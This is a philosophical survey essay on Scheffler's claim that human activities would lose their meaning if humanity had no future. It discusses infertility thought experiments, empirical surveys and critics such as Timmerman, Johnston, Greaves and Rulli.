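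Only 23 per cent of participants (50 of 213) chose the difference between 80 per cent and everybody when the catastrophe killed people, compared with 47 per cent (97 of 208) when it sterilised them. Schubert and colleagues conclude that deaths draw people's attention away from the loss of the future, which supports Scheffler's decision to move from the asteroid to infertility. But the result was weaker when they repeated the experiment in the United States, where the figures were 19 per cent for killing (27 of 144) and 29 per cent for sterilisation (44 of 153). That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

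These results are awkward for Scheffler in one respect. Only universal sterilisation ends humanity, yet most people in both countries thought the difference between no catastrophe and the sterilisation of 80 per cent was larger than the difference between the sterilisation of 80 per cent and of everyone. They may have been thinking of all the people who would be unable to have children, since the first step sterilises four times as many people as the second. They were also making a moral judgement rather than saying what would motivate them. Still, if the end of humanity as such were as overwhelming as Scheffler believes, one would expect it to have a clearer effect on their answers.

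Another of the experiment's results fits Scheffler's view that people seldom think about the human future because they take it for granted. Schubert and colleagues gave a separate British group the version with killing, but first asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The share who chose the difference between 80 per cent and everybody rose from 23 to 50 per cent.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two samples of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one of Chinese people (143). In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that it would be bad if humanity went extinct within the next hundred years, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. One of the reasons people endorsed most strongly was that all human progress would be lost, which is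 close to what Scheffler says about traditions. But most participants had a violent catastrophe in mind, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge a world in which everyone dies in old age.

Even a survey that described the infertility scenario properly would record only what people imagine they would do. Lerner suggests that this may be all Scheffler needs, because Scheffler wants to clarify the values we have now, and people who had lived through the end of births might have different ones.

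## Whether people would be right to lose confidence in their activities

People can lose interest in things that are still worth doing. Depressed people often lose interest in their jobs and friendships, but this doesn't show that those have become worthless. So even if the afterlife conjecture is true, the people of an infertile world might be wrong to lose confidence in their activities.

### Three kinds of dependence

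In his second lecture, Scheffler distinguishes three claims. Attitudinal dependence means that things matter to us only while we are confident that humanity will go on. Evaluative dependence means that things are in fact valuable only if humanity will go on, whatever anyone believes. Justificatory dependence means that we have good reason to care about things only if humanity will go on.

Suppose a virus made everyone on earth sterile last night and nobody has found out. If only attitudinal dependence holds, people will go to work this morning as happily as ever, and they will be right to do so. If evaluative dependence holds, much of their work has already lost its value. If justificatory dependence holds, they no longer have good reason to care about it, though nobody could blame them for not knowing.

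The afterlife conjecture is about what people would think and feel, so it directly supports only attitudinal dependence. To argue for evaluative dependence, the view that the value of people's activities depends on humanity actually having a future, Scheffler uses the example of a drug that makes people falsely believe it has one. Someone who thinks their work is worthless because humanity is about to end would not expect the drug to make the work valuable, only to make them think it was. They therefore seem to believe that its value depends on a real future.

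Scheffler then imagines an all-powerful being that offers to make things matter to us again. It can restore humanity's future and our justified belief in it, or it can give us the drug. He thinks we would not find these options equally good, because on the drug we would care about our activities without good reason. If he is right, we also accept justificatory dependence.

This choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because a woman who thought her garden just as worthwhile without future generations would also choose the real future. She would like humanity to survive and would rather not be deceived. The earlier case, in which you are only offered the drug, avoids this problem. But it starts with someone who already thinks her work has lost its value, so it can only clarify what she believes.

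Scheffler says the argument suggests that we tacitly accept evaluative and justificatory dependence, and that both theses could still be false. Some readers think he goes further. In Boston Review, Mark Johnston argues that Scheffler clearly regards the despair as reasonable, citing his statement that we need humanity to have a future, not just to believe it has one. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, also takes him to hold that many projects would objectively lose their significance.

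Scheffler's own verdict depends on the activity. He does not find it plausible that cancer research, work on earthquake safety, or efforts to ensure the survival of a community or tradition would keep their value if humanity were about to disappear. He is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and a political philosopher who no longer sees the value of writing more articles on John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Scheffler sees some appeal in the idea that both would be mistaken. But he is also tempted to say they would have discovered that the value of such work depends more than we realised on its place in a continuing human history.

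Some people who lost confidence in their activities might only have realized that those activities were not very important to begin with. Another article on the difference principle is usually a small contribution to a long debate, and its author may already have had doubts about it. It would be harder to say the same of a scholar who was about to decipher a lost script. People would have perhaps seventy years to read the texts, which seems long enough to make them worth reading.

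### Why much of the value might survive

Many religious people have thought that nothing would matter without a life after death. Scheffler observes that people who do not expect one nevertheless "carry on quite nicely", with projects and relationships they care about deeply. He concludes that the survival of humanity does more than the hope of heaven to keep other things mattering to us. But the believers' prediction was sincere and still proved wrong for a great many people, which is a reason for caution about predictions like Scheffler's. He has to guess how people would live in an infertile world, because there is none to observe.

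Susan Wolf is more hopeful about the last generation. According to Timmerman, she thinks people could recognise that "they are all in this together" and find solidarity with others they would never otherwise have known. They would still want to help those close to them, and they would have plenty to do, since a shrinking population would have to look after one another and keep the water running.

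Critics have also used the infertility scenario itself to argue against Scheffler. They argue that everybody in it lives a full life and, until near the end, has other people to share it with. These people might come to value different things and still live meaningful lives. Scheffler can accept much of this. As Altshuler points out, Scheffler grants that many projects might keep their value, and he often disagrees with his critics mainly about how many would and how much they would keep.

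Timmerman answers that people could make up for what they lost. He imagines a young cancer researcher who reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value. When she learns of the infertility, she realises that her research will contribute less than she thought. But if she takes up new projects that bring the total to at least what she had expected, her life is no worse overall than she had reason to think it would be. He argues that most people could do this, provided they had many years left and society did not collapse.

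One of his reasons is that the infertile world would create new kinds of useful work. It would need more therapists, for example, and careers advisers for people whose jobs had depended on new children. He also thinks that people could stop making sacrifices for later generations. They could drive inefficient cars, eat food flown in from around the world and build golf courses that use absurd amounts of water. This goes too far, because the youngest people would have to live with the pollution for many decades. (James's characters have at least taken his advice about golf.)

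Timmerman's main argument is that people could still do good for the living, above all by fighting global poverty. If the cancer researcher resigned, somebody equally qualified would probably replace her, but effective charities are short of money, and he thinks that even someone with a moderate income could save hundreds of lives. Scheffler already accepts that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, so he can hardly object that this work would become pointless too. According to Timmerman, Scheffler instead doubts that people would take up comparably meaningful projects. Timmerman replies that his own claim is about what people ought to do.

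But people can fight poverty now. The researcher does better only because she had not been doing the most valuable work open to her, and someone who already gave most of her income to charity would have less room to improve. The kind of work would also change, because Timmerman speaks of children who would live to adulthood instead of dying, and within twenty years there would be no children to save.

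Even if everyone's life went as well as expected, Timmerman thinks people could reasonably be sorry about the infertility. He compares them to a family, the Griswolds, who study art history for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre. The museum burns down the night before their visit, so they go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the Louvre. They are still right to regret missing the paintings and the wasted preparation.

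He also uses a grimmer case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more good years, but it would erase your memory and radically change your character and values. Even if you would be better off taking it, you could reasonably dread it, because you would lose the things you now care about and have planned for. In an infertile world, someone who had built her life around having children might similarly be right to grieve, even if she could find other things to live for.

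These cases show that grief and loss of confidence need different justifications. The Griswolds have good reason to be sad about the Louvre, but this gives them no reason to think less of Versailles. Likewise, people in an infertile world could be right to mourn the end of humanity but still be wrong to give up playing the piano.

### Joy without a future

Johnston thinks that some things need no future to justify them. He lists eating, drinking, conversation, music, games, making love, raising children and telling stories, and says that the joy they bring is a proper response to something good and needs no confirmation from later generations. He also sees value in helping people who are now in distress and in being thankful for what human beings have already had. He thinks this thankfulness might sustain the last people, although horror would mute it.

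The people in James's novel try most of these pleasures and feel little joy, but this doesn't show that they are right to lose confidence in them. If Theo listens to Bach and feels nothing, the music may still deserve a response. To justify their loss of confidence, Scheffler would need his more speculative suggestion, that our whole idea of a good life depends on a continuing chain of generations, and he offers it only as a possibility.

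Johnston's examples do not affect what Scheffler says about cancer research, but they count against his broadest claim, that without a human future "the very idea that things matter" would no longer have a secure place in our thinking. So do Scheffler's own exceptions, since a man with a kidney stone would easily understand the idea that something matters.

### Scheffler's later book

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain that he seeks reasons to care about future people that do not rest on moral duty. He finds four: our own interest in living valuable lives, our love of humanity, our wish to preserve what we value, and a kind of reciprocity, since we depend on future people as they depend on us.

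The first of these reasons commits Scheffler more openly to evaluative dependence. In a passage that the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes in her review, he says that the value of many of the things we do depends on humanity surviving "long after we ourselves are gone". This is a claim about value itself, whereas in the lectures he had mostly described what we tacitly believe.

According to Meijers and Wolters, Scheffler also thinks intellectual work might need a future because taking part in projects that outlast us helps us think more creatively about human societies and the possibilities open to them. This gives the historian of Bulgaria a better reason to worry, because an infertile society would have fewer possibilities to think about. But it would still have to govern itself for the rest of the century as its population shrank and aged, and knowing how earlier societies coped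 with decline could be useful.

Scheffler's argument about preservation is that the end of humanity would also end singing, friendship, jokes and the practice of valuing things. This is a good reason to want humanity to survive, but not a reason to think that tonight's singing is worth less, because something can be fully valuable even when it is about to end.

Greaves questions the basic assumption that our lives are more valuable if future generations exist. She distinguishes it from the claim that we live better lives by taking future generations into account if they are going to exist. The second claim can be true without the first. A man with neighbours lives better if he is considerate to them, but this does not show that a hermit's life is worse. Greaves also doubts that it is healthy to want so much to be needed, and suggests that people might learn to appreciate the here and now.

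Tina Rulli's *On value dependence and meliorative projects* (2021) compares the last generation to a person who is about to die. If such a person can still find much value in the rest of her life, Rulli asks, why shouldn't humanity? Scheffler had already objected to this kind of analogy, and Rulli answers his objection.

Comparing people in the infertile world to a dying woman is helpful but imperfect. A dying woman often takes comfort in the thought that her children will be all right and that somebody will finish her book. People in the infertile world would lack this comfort, but most of them would have decades to live, while she may have only weeks. She may spend those weeks with friends and music, and she does not value these only for the sake of her heirs.

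Rulli also discusses meliorative projects, which aim to make things better for people. She agrees that they are valuable only if there are future people to benefit, but denies that this is a reason for such people to exist. Nobody should create patients so that a cure can be used. If cancer research becomes unnecessary because no one is left to fall ill, the researcher has lost her purpose, but that loss does not by itself make the end of humanity bad. Rulli still agrees with Scheffler that many of our activities presuppose humanity's survival and that we are already committed to it.

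### How much future is enough

Humanity will end eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote, and that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his natural death.

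Scheffler takes it as a fact that people are not usually troubled as Alvy is. He says they need humanity to survive "for a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths. He is not sure they have a reason for drawing the line there. He guesses that they simply do not know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

If that is the whole explanation, it does not justify anyone's calm. Perhaps Alvy is right and the rest of us lack imagination, or perhaps we are right to be calm and people in an infertile world should try to be calmer. In a footnote, Scheffler mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argued in 2002 that, since humanity will die out some day, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later. Lenman thinks we still have reasons, connected with our own generation, to prefer that it happen later.

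A simpler answer is that some activities need only as much future as it takes to achieve their aims. A slow search for a cure might need a century, and a choir that wants to train its successors needs at least one more generation, but neither needs a billion years. Alvy's homework needs less than either, because he would have some seventy years to use his arithmetic. On this view, people have good reason to care how far away the end is, but its approach would not undermine every activity.

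### Johnston's regress

The eventual end of humanity is a bigger problem if the people who come after us have to live well for our own lives to be worthwhile. Johnston imagines futures in which humanity consists of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, pacified fodder for hungry aliens, or people who do nothing except appear on reality shows. He finds these at least as demoralising as extinction. So if our lives are worthwhile only if humanity has a future, it seems that future must contain worthwhile lives.

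Suppose that people can live worthwhile lives only if some of those who come after them do so too. Since humanity will end, there will be a last generation. Nobody comes after its members, so their lives are not worthwhile. Only they come after their parents' generation, so their parents' lives are not worthwhile either. The same reasoning applies to their grandparents, and so on back to the first human beings, which means that nobody has ever lived a worthwhile life.

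Johnston calls such a requirement a "Ponzi condition", after the fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Only an infinite series of generations could satisfy it. He heard another example at a dinner party, where a devoted mother said that nobody can flourish without children who flourish.

The regress refutes the requirement that successors live worthwhile lives, but that requirement is stronger than anything Scheffler clearly says. He says that humanity must have a future if many things are to matter as they do now. The last generation doesn't meet this condition, and those shortly before it may not either if the future has to be long. But people who live long before the end do meet it, because it requires only that others follow them. Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler would accept the stronger claim, but he doesn't see how anyone could comfortably accept the weaker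 claim and reject the stronger one, given how bleak a future of aliens and reality shows would be.

According to Altshuler, the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir thought that a project stays meaningful only if other people can take it up and build on it, as engineers hope that people will use their bridges. The very last person could not meet this condition, but his parents could if he used a bridge they had built, even if his own life went badly.

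The regress also assumes that a life is either worthwhile or not, but Scheffler often says that things would matter less. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the value of each generation's lives depends on how well the next generation's lives go. The last generation's lives would have 50 per cent of their full value, their parents' 75 per cent, their grandparents' about 88 per cent, and those of the tenth generation from the end 99.9 per cent. So successors could matter a great deal, and it would still be reasonable for Alvy to do his homework.

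### What kind of successors

In his footnote about a new species of nonhuman persons, Scheffler also considers whether what matters to us is the survival of people who share our values and carry on our traditions. If so, nonhuman persons who shared our values might do just as well, and human beings who didn't share them would not help.

Most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, but Scheffler thinks we also want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change, sometimes in ways we would not welcome. He thinks a new species would be second best, partly because we could not imagine having a place among its members as we can among our own descendants. His later book keeps this emphasis. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, notes that Scheffler thinks it essential to focus on future generations rather than on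 future persons or sentient beings in general.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler suggests that the survival of other species would be the next best thing to the survival of our own, but a weak replacement because they would not remember us.

Scheffler may well be right about what would console us, but which successors our activities need in order to keep their value is a separate question. A cure for a human cancer would probably be useless to a species with different bodies. Evensong would need successors who cared about it, whatever they looked like. A mathematical proof would need only someone who could follow it. If we would still rather leave the proof to human beings, that is because we are attached to them, not because it would be worth less to anyone else.
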